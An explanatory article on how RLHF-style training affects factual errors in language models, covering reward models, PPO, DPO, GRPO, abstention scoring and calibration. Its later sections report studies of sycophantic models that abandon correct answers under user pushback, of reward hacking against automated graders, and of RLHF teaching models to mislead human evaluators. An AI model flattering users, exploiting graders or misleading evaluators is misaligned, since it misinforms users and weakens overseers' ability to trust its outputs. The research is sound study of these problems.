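# Reducing factual errors in language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback: methods, computing cost and transfer to new domains

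## Factual errors and how feedback training works

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). When a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination or a factual error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects a model's behaviour after it has learned language from a large body of text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then learns to write answers that score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, list RLHF among the effective remedies for hallucination, alongside letting a model look things up and checking its answers for consistency. They add that even the best models still hallucinate.

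In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A birthday cannot be inferred from a person's name, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on hallucination. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining (the initial stage of learning from text) is expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors.

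Some errors, such as a wrong birthday, come from gaps in what the model has learned. Others contradict a text that the user has supplied, for instance when a model summarises a report and adds a figure that the report lacks. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind extrinsic and the second intrinsic. In one of its examples, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. Intrinsic errors are easier to check because the document is at hand, whereas the evidence on an extrinsic error could be anywhere in the training data.

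Bang and colleagues also do not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data, a distinction that much other work ignores. For example, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, "Tokyo, 2021" is wrong but not a hallucination. Comparing answers only with a list of correct ones does not separate such errors from hallucinations.

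### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.

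In the second step people compare answers instead of writing them. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs: nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises the loss

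$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, it is in effect predicting with 88% probability that a rater would choose that answer, and the loss is small (0.13). If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13.

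The formula uses only the difference between scores and has no term for truth. A reward model favours true answers to the extent that raters recognised and preferred them. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to consider truthfulness, but they prioritised helpfulness during training, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward models were about 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the raters they had learned from.

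The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes answers to new prompts and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective compactly:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

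Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from the first step. The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The right-hand term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes that movement. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the frozen copy has a penalty of about $2.3\beta$.

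According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and also keeps its answers varied. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts too far can score highly with answers that no rater would like. Maximising reward alone could also reduce the policy's answers to a few high-scoring replies.

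Ouyang and colleagues maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score to give the reward. Another network, the value model, predicts this reward. The answer's advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and it limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

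### Simpler algorithms and automatic checkers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for $r$, this means that the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so one can put the expression straight into the reward model's loss:

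$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big],$$

where $h_w$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the preferred answer $y_w$, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer $y_l$.

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The corrections are largest where the model has the order most wrong. The model generates no text during training, so DPO takes little compute, but the pairs show the mistakes of the model that produced them, which the current model may no longer make.

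Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective and gives 10 points if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. It applies the method to mathematics problems and to instruction-following tasks that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds factual questions, checked by database lookup, to the list of suitable domains and describes the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage. The all-or-nothing reward matters a great deal for hallucination because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model loses no reward by guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

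Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, changes how the algorithm decides whether an answer was better than expected. PPO needs a value model for this, typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the memory by letting the policy answer each question many times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*) and comparing the answers with one another. If the $G$ answers to a question earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

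$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives this same value. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most current RLVR systems use GRPO.

Whether training discourages abstaining then depends on the reward. Suppose a group of four answers contains one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ternary reward instead: +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong. The advantages become 1.51 for the correct answer, 0.30 for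 "I don't know" and −0.90 for each wrong one. Abstaining now scores above the group's average, so the policy will abstain more often on this question. If all four answers had been wrong, all four advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group under either reward.

No human rater takes part in that calculation, or in much recent training for factual accuracy. Wei and colleagues use a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge answers against reference answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the evaluations that people used to give. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats this method as a descendant of RLHF. Strictly speaking, it is no longer learning from human feedback, but it has the same components: a policy, a score for its answers and usually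 a penalty for straying from the starting model. Only the source of the score differs, and disputes about factual errors are largely about the score. An automated checker is not necessarily more reliable than a human rater. A language model that decides whether two phrases mean the same thing can make mistakes of judgement, unlike a program that compares two numbers, and a policy may learn to exploit those mistakes during training.

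The term "RLHF-style training" covers this whole family, including DPO.

### Counting errors and abstentions

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A single accuracy figure isn't enough to describe a model that can abstain. The table shows three invented models that each received the same 100 questions. For simplicity, each model attaches one fixed level of confidence to all its answers.

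| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 15 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 45 | 8 |
| Coverage | 95% | 55% | 92% |
| Error rate | 45% | 15% | 12% |
| Share correct among answers given | 53% | 73% | 87% |
| AA hallucination rate | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Gap between confidence and share correct | 37 points | 2 points | 3 points |

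Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Neither is informative alone, since a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero but is useless. "Reliable accuracy", as listed in the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), is the share of given answers that are correct, and it measures how far a user can trust an answer from the model. Model B knows less than Model A, but its answers deserve more trust. Whether B is also the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one.

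Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Model A's stated confidence is 90%, but it is right 53% of the time, so it is badly overconfident. When a model's confidence varies, researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by stated confidence, calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. For example, a model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

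The term "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. Wei and colleagues use it for what the table calls the error rate. The table's AA hallucination rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It is the share of wrong answers among only those questions that the model did not answer correctly, which covers wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, keeps this definition. The rate is useful for measuring how readily a model guesses wrongly when it does not have the answer, but it does not measure how often the model gives wrong answers across all questions.

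The two measures can rank models in opposite order. Model C gives fewer wrong answers than Model B, 12 against 15, but its AA hallucination rate is higher, 60% against 25%. This is because C's 12 wrong answers are out of only 20 failures, while B's 15 are out of 60. The AA rate can also rise without any new errors. If Model B learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would still give 15 wrong answers, but out of 40 failures instead of 60, and its AA rate would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

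The two are easy to confuse. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the AA rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which add up to 142%. The figures are consistent under Artificial Analysis' own definition. The model did not correctly answer 46% of the questions, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, so its error rate over all questions was about 40%. Subtracting this from the 54% correct leaves a net score close to the 13 that the article reports.

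Ouyang and colleagues report that the hallucination rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. They counted outputs that contained invented material in tasks such as summarisation, where everything should come from the supplied text. The figures therefore measure intrinsic errors, not how often either model would get a fact such as a person's birthday wrong.

There are three competing views of how RLHF-style training affects factual errors. The first, which builds on the argument of Kalai and colleagues, is that models guess because the usual scoring rewards guessing, and that a reward which ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer can prevent much of this. The second, stated briefly in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that reward models learn this preference, and that training therefore makes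 models more confidently wrong. The third is that RLHF-style training is largely unnecessary, because methods that need less computing, such as looking facts up, comparing several answers to the same question or fine-tuning on fixed examples, reduce errors just as well.

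## The case for rewarding models that admit ignorance

The view that models guess because training rewards guessing predates the work of Kalai and colleagues. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued for it in an April 2023 public lecture (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). He focused mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers.

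### How imitation teaches a model to invent

According to a summary of the lecture on the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman thinks of a pretrained model as containing a graph of linked facts. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn this graph into answers. Suppose one fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". The graph already contains this fact, so the example teaches the model to answer from the graph. Another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, which never came up in the pretraining text, with the answer "Solo". This fact is missing from the graph, so the example trains the model to answer other questions even when it lacks the facts.

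The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts a particular model has. Using a stronger model to write the answers has the same flaw. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has facts that the small model lacks.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had described the mechanism in December 2021 in a short post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose an expert knows some fact $h$ and writes a text $x$ that depends on it. A model that has to imitate the expert without knowing $h$ can do no better than match the overall probability

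$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution amounts to picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each value, and then writing as if that value were known. With birthdays, the expert always gives a date and never writes "I don't know", so a model that has no information about the date imitates the expert best by giving a random date in the same confident tone. Gao adds that nothing in the output shows which facts the model had to fill in.

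In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers and then receives a score. If it invents dates, most will be wrong and score badly, regardless of what the expert knows. Schulman therefore proposed using imitation to teach a model forms of caution, such as expressing doubt or challenging a false premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), but limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. When the user supplies a text to summarise or translate, the model has all the facts it needs, and imitation works well. Goldberg also uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method that scores the model's own answers, so the argument does not favour PPO over simpler algorithms.

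One reader commented under the essay that the InstructGPT experiments are evidence against Goldberg's claim, because models trained only to imitate written answers hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Either way, the figures provide little evidence for or against the claim, because they measure intrinsic errors in the kind of task for which Goldberg recommends imitation.

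Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose facts were new to it. The model learned these examples more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. Goldberg's readers also objected that fine-tuning can store a new fact just as pretraining does, so the model would no longer be inventing anything. In this experiment, the model did eventually store the new facts, but its other answers got worse as it did.

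It is less clear that Schulman identified the right cause. Dang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the damage shows up in questions the model could answer before. A habit of guessing should mostly affect questions it could never answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as a by-product of knowledge that degrades during training. Their remedy is self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from its own outputs, with no reward for admitting ignorance. The experiments support Schulman's warning about fine-tuning on unknown facts more firmly than his explanation or his remedy.

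### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

Schulman's argument starts with fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues show in their preprint of September 2025 that the trouble begins earlier, in pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed cut-off and rejecting the rest. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of mistakes as a judge, when it judges an even mix of true statements and random false ones. A good model makes few spelling mistakes as either a judge or a writer, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a judge can't tell a person's true birthday from the 364 false dates if that birthday was not in the training text.

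To estimate how many such people there are, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. Turing's estimate is that 20% of further mentions would concern people who have not come up yet. Facts that appear once are thus a gauge of how many facts are missing altogether. The share of training examples that contain such a one-off fact is called the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. For facts with no pattern, the bound is

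$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s(N), \qquad \text{where } s(N) = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. On the left is the share of the model's outputs that are false. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $s(N)$ allows for chance and shrinks as the training text grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, $2/m$ is about 0.5 percentage points and $s(N)$ about 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% if $\delta$ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. For the same figures, an efficient algorithm exists that gets the error rate down to about 20%.

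The remaining term, $\delta$, distinguishes a pretrained model from a cautious one. To define it, the probabilities that the model gives to each statement that it rates as more probable than the cut-off are added up, and $\delta$ is the difference between this total and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ calibration, though it concerns how probable the model finds whole statements, not any confidence that it expresses in words.

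The bound weakens as $\delta$ grows. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, but it imitates its training text very poorly. The theorem therefore explains why a model hallucinates at the end of pretraining. Later training could still remove the errors, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why so many remain.

### Why accuracy scoring makes guessing optimal

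The second argument is that most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" always earns zero, while even a wild guess might earn a point. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Kalai and colleagues call the proof of this trivial and are more concerned with how widely it applies. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

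In an article accompanying the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would place o4-mini two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in more than how often they guess, so this is not a controlled comparison.

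A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot L.$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L = 3$ points and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A model with a 60% chance would score an average of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain, while one with a 90% chance would average $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points and should answer. C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input they cannot classify.

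If abstaining earns $a$ points instead of zero, the threshold becomes $(a+L)/(1+L)$. In the earlier GRPO example, the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 therefore has a threshold of 50%. The reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer has $a = -1$ and $L = 1$, so its threshold is zero and guessing on every question maximizes the expected score. Partial credit for abstaining can set the threshold just as well as a penalty for wrong answers. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is again 75%.

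The effect on a whole test depends on how the model's chance of being right varies across questions. The table covers a hypothetical model on a test of 100 questions. Its chance of being right is 90% on 40 questions, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30. The model estimates these chances accurately and always chooses the option with the higher expected score.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers if its chance exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
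|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 |

A penalty of 1 removes 27 wrong answers and loses only 3 correct ones, because most of the answers it suppresses are wild guesses. Raising the penalty to 3 removes another 12 wrong answers and loses 18 correct ones. The model has learned the same facts in every row, so the penalty can only change which questions it answers.

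### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use. A wrong date matters more in a legal filing than in a pub quiz, and if a test doesn't state its penalty, developers have to guess which threshold its designers had in mind. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the threshold into the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, since a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This reverses Chow's rule by choosing the threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% gives 9.

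Exams have long used penalties of this kind. India's engineering entrance exam has them, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues make two additions. The first is to state the threshold explicitly, so that a single model can do well at every setting by guessing freely when mistakes carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is large. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The second addition is to put the penalties into the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing.

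The version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026 focuses on evaluation, as its new title indicates, and adds an experiment. According to the notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the experiment tests four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about when to abstain.

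Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored, though they accept that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They argue that scoring rules influence training because developers build models to do well on leaderboards. The preprint supports this with the count of benchmarks and the proof about guessing, but has no experiment in which new scoring led to a differently trained model. The SimpleQA experiment changes the instructions but not the training. For RLVR with an all-or-nothing reward, however, the argument doesn't depend on leaderboards, because the proof applies directly to training.

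### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. They are replying to the common objection that no reward can cure hallucination because it is inevitable. A 2024 *Scientific American* article was titled *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, and several theoretical papers reach similar conclusions.

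The reply is correct, but such a system would be of little use as a general assistant. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains accepts the second outcome. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A model can avoid hallucinations if it withholds enough answers, but how many it must withhold has to be measured.

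Kalai and colleagues disagree with those who expect the problem to disappear as models become more accurate or look more things up. They argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. Search reduces errors, but when a model finds nothing, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

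A third complaint is that the categories "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too crude. A useful answer may give a rough date or ask what the user meant, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but defend the three categories as an improvement on only "correct" and "wrong". They leave finer ways of expressing doubt to other work.

### What the argument assumes

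The threshold rule is useful only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Schulman thought that models can, at least for simple questions. Kalai and colleagues add that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model than answering correctly. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence.

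Suppose the invented model above still gets 57 of the 100 questions right when it answers them all, but can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones and so has to treat them all alike. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering everything earns $57 - 43 \times 3 = -72$ points, and abstaining on everything earns zero. The model's best policy is therefore to refuse every question, including the 40 on which it is nearly always right. Under the same penalty, a model that could tell them apart would answer the questions it was likely enough to get right and abstain on the rest.

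The argument also depends on training finding the best policy. Goldberg points out that a model that never says "I don't know" at the start of training never earns the reward for saying it, so it can't learn to say it from the reward. He suggests first teaching the phrase by imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning. He also warns that the model may learn to use the phrase too often, and that the scores are hard to get right. Gao sees a problem with the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. It penalizes changes that fix overconfidence as much as any other changes, so a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward may also stop it from becoming better calibrated.

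Finally, a person or a program has to grade the answers. This is easy when the question asks for someone's birthday. Long answers are harder to grade because they usually mix true and false statements. The Decoder reports that Schulman gave the example of a single error in 100 lines of code. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim. Even for short answers, a grading model's mistakes can restore some of the reward for bluffing.

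Schulman had a more specific worry about the reward models of classic RLHF. They learn which of two answers people prefer, and this says little about how much better one answer is than the other. The threshold depends on exactly that. If a reward model gives the scores $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ to a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, the policy should answer when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

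In the standard loss, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over "I don't know" 95% of the time, and choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer 60% of the time, because they often fail to notice that the answer is wrong. The gaps are then the log odds, $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ and $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Although these raters rank the three kinds of answer in the right order, a model trained on their choices would do best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeded $0.41/(2.94+0.41)$, or about 12%. If they chose the wrong answer over "I don't know" more often than not, this threshold would fall below zero and the model should never abstain. Schulman said that human approval in RLHF tracks "what's convincing, what sounds right".

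## The case that feedback training makes models more confidently wrong

The opposing view builds on Schulman's warning that a model trained on human approval may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Using an automatic checker avoids the raters' bias toward confident answers, but if the checker rewards only correct answers, the model earns nothing for saying it doesn't know.

### Sycophancy

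Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. In one test they objected to the assistant's answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%. The models could answer correctly when nobody pushed them towards a wrong answer, so gaps in knowledge don't explain these errors.

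Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters encourage this by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted from these labels which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But the effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The risk is therefore greatest when a user believes something false, because truth and agreement then conflict.

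Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception than to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure makes the reward model look worse than it is, because the plain corrections gave no explanation and the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

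It is less clear that training on such scores makes a model more sycophantic. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to flatter users about their work and repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

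In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Base models, which have only had pretraining, rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Some of the 13 had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so imitating example responses seems to be enough to produce the behaviour, though preference training may add to it.

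Researchers do not measure sycophancy consistently. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it in the literature and no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The lack of research on perception is a serious gap in work on flattery, but it matters less for factual errors, because switching an answer from China to India is a mistake regardless of how the user perceives it.

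### Reward models that favour high confidence

Raters may also favour confidence itself. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers from a standard test of reward models. They showed reward models two versions of each answer, one with a score between 7 and 10 and one with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad, even though the scores carried no information about quality.

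Leng and colleagues also compared models' confidence scores on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. After PPO or DPO, most scores were near the top of the scale, whereas the earlier scores were more spread out. The results give mixed support to Leng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary PPO harms calibration. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without written reasoning. For Mistral-7B without written reasoning, the error rose on five of the six datasets, each time by less than two percentage points.

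A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence does not drop. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B with written reasoning had a calibration error of 44% before PPO and 26% after, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which comes to about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after, so the error fell because the model solved more problems.

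Leng and colleagues tested the reward model's bias more directly in another run. The prompts in ordinary PPO training did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had no high scores to reward. In the new run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the reward model stayed the same. Llama3-8B's calibration error was then higher than before PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the error without written reasoning rose from 46% to 55%, whereas ordinary PPO had lowered it to 43%. Correcting the reward model's preference for high scores reduced the error with little or no loss of accuracy.

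### Errors that evaluators miss

A policy that exploits flaws in a reward model may produce answers that score highly but look absurd to any reader, and developers can notice and reject these. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces answers that mislead human evaluators as well as the reward model.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers first fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then trained them further with PPO. They hired 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming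 task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know which version of the model had produced the work, and they earned more for correct judgements.

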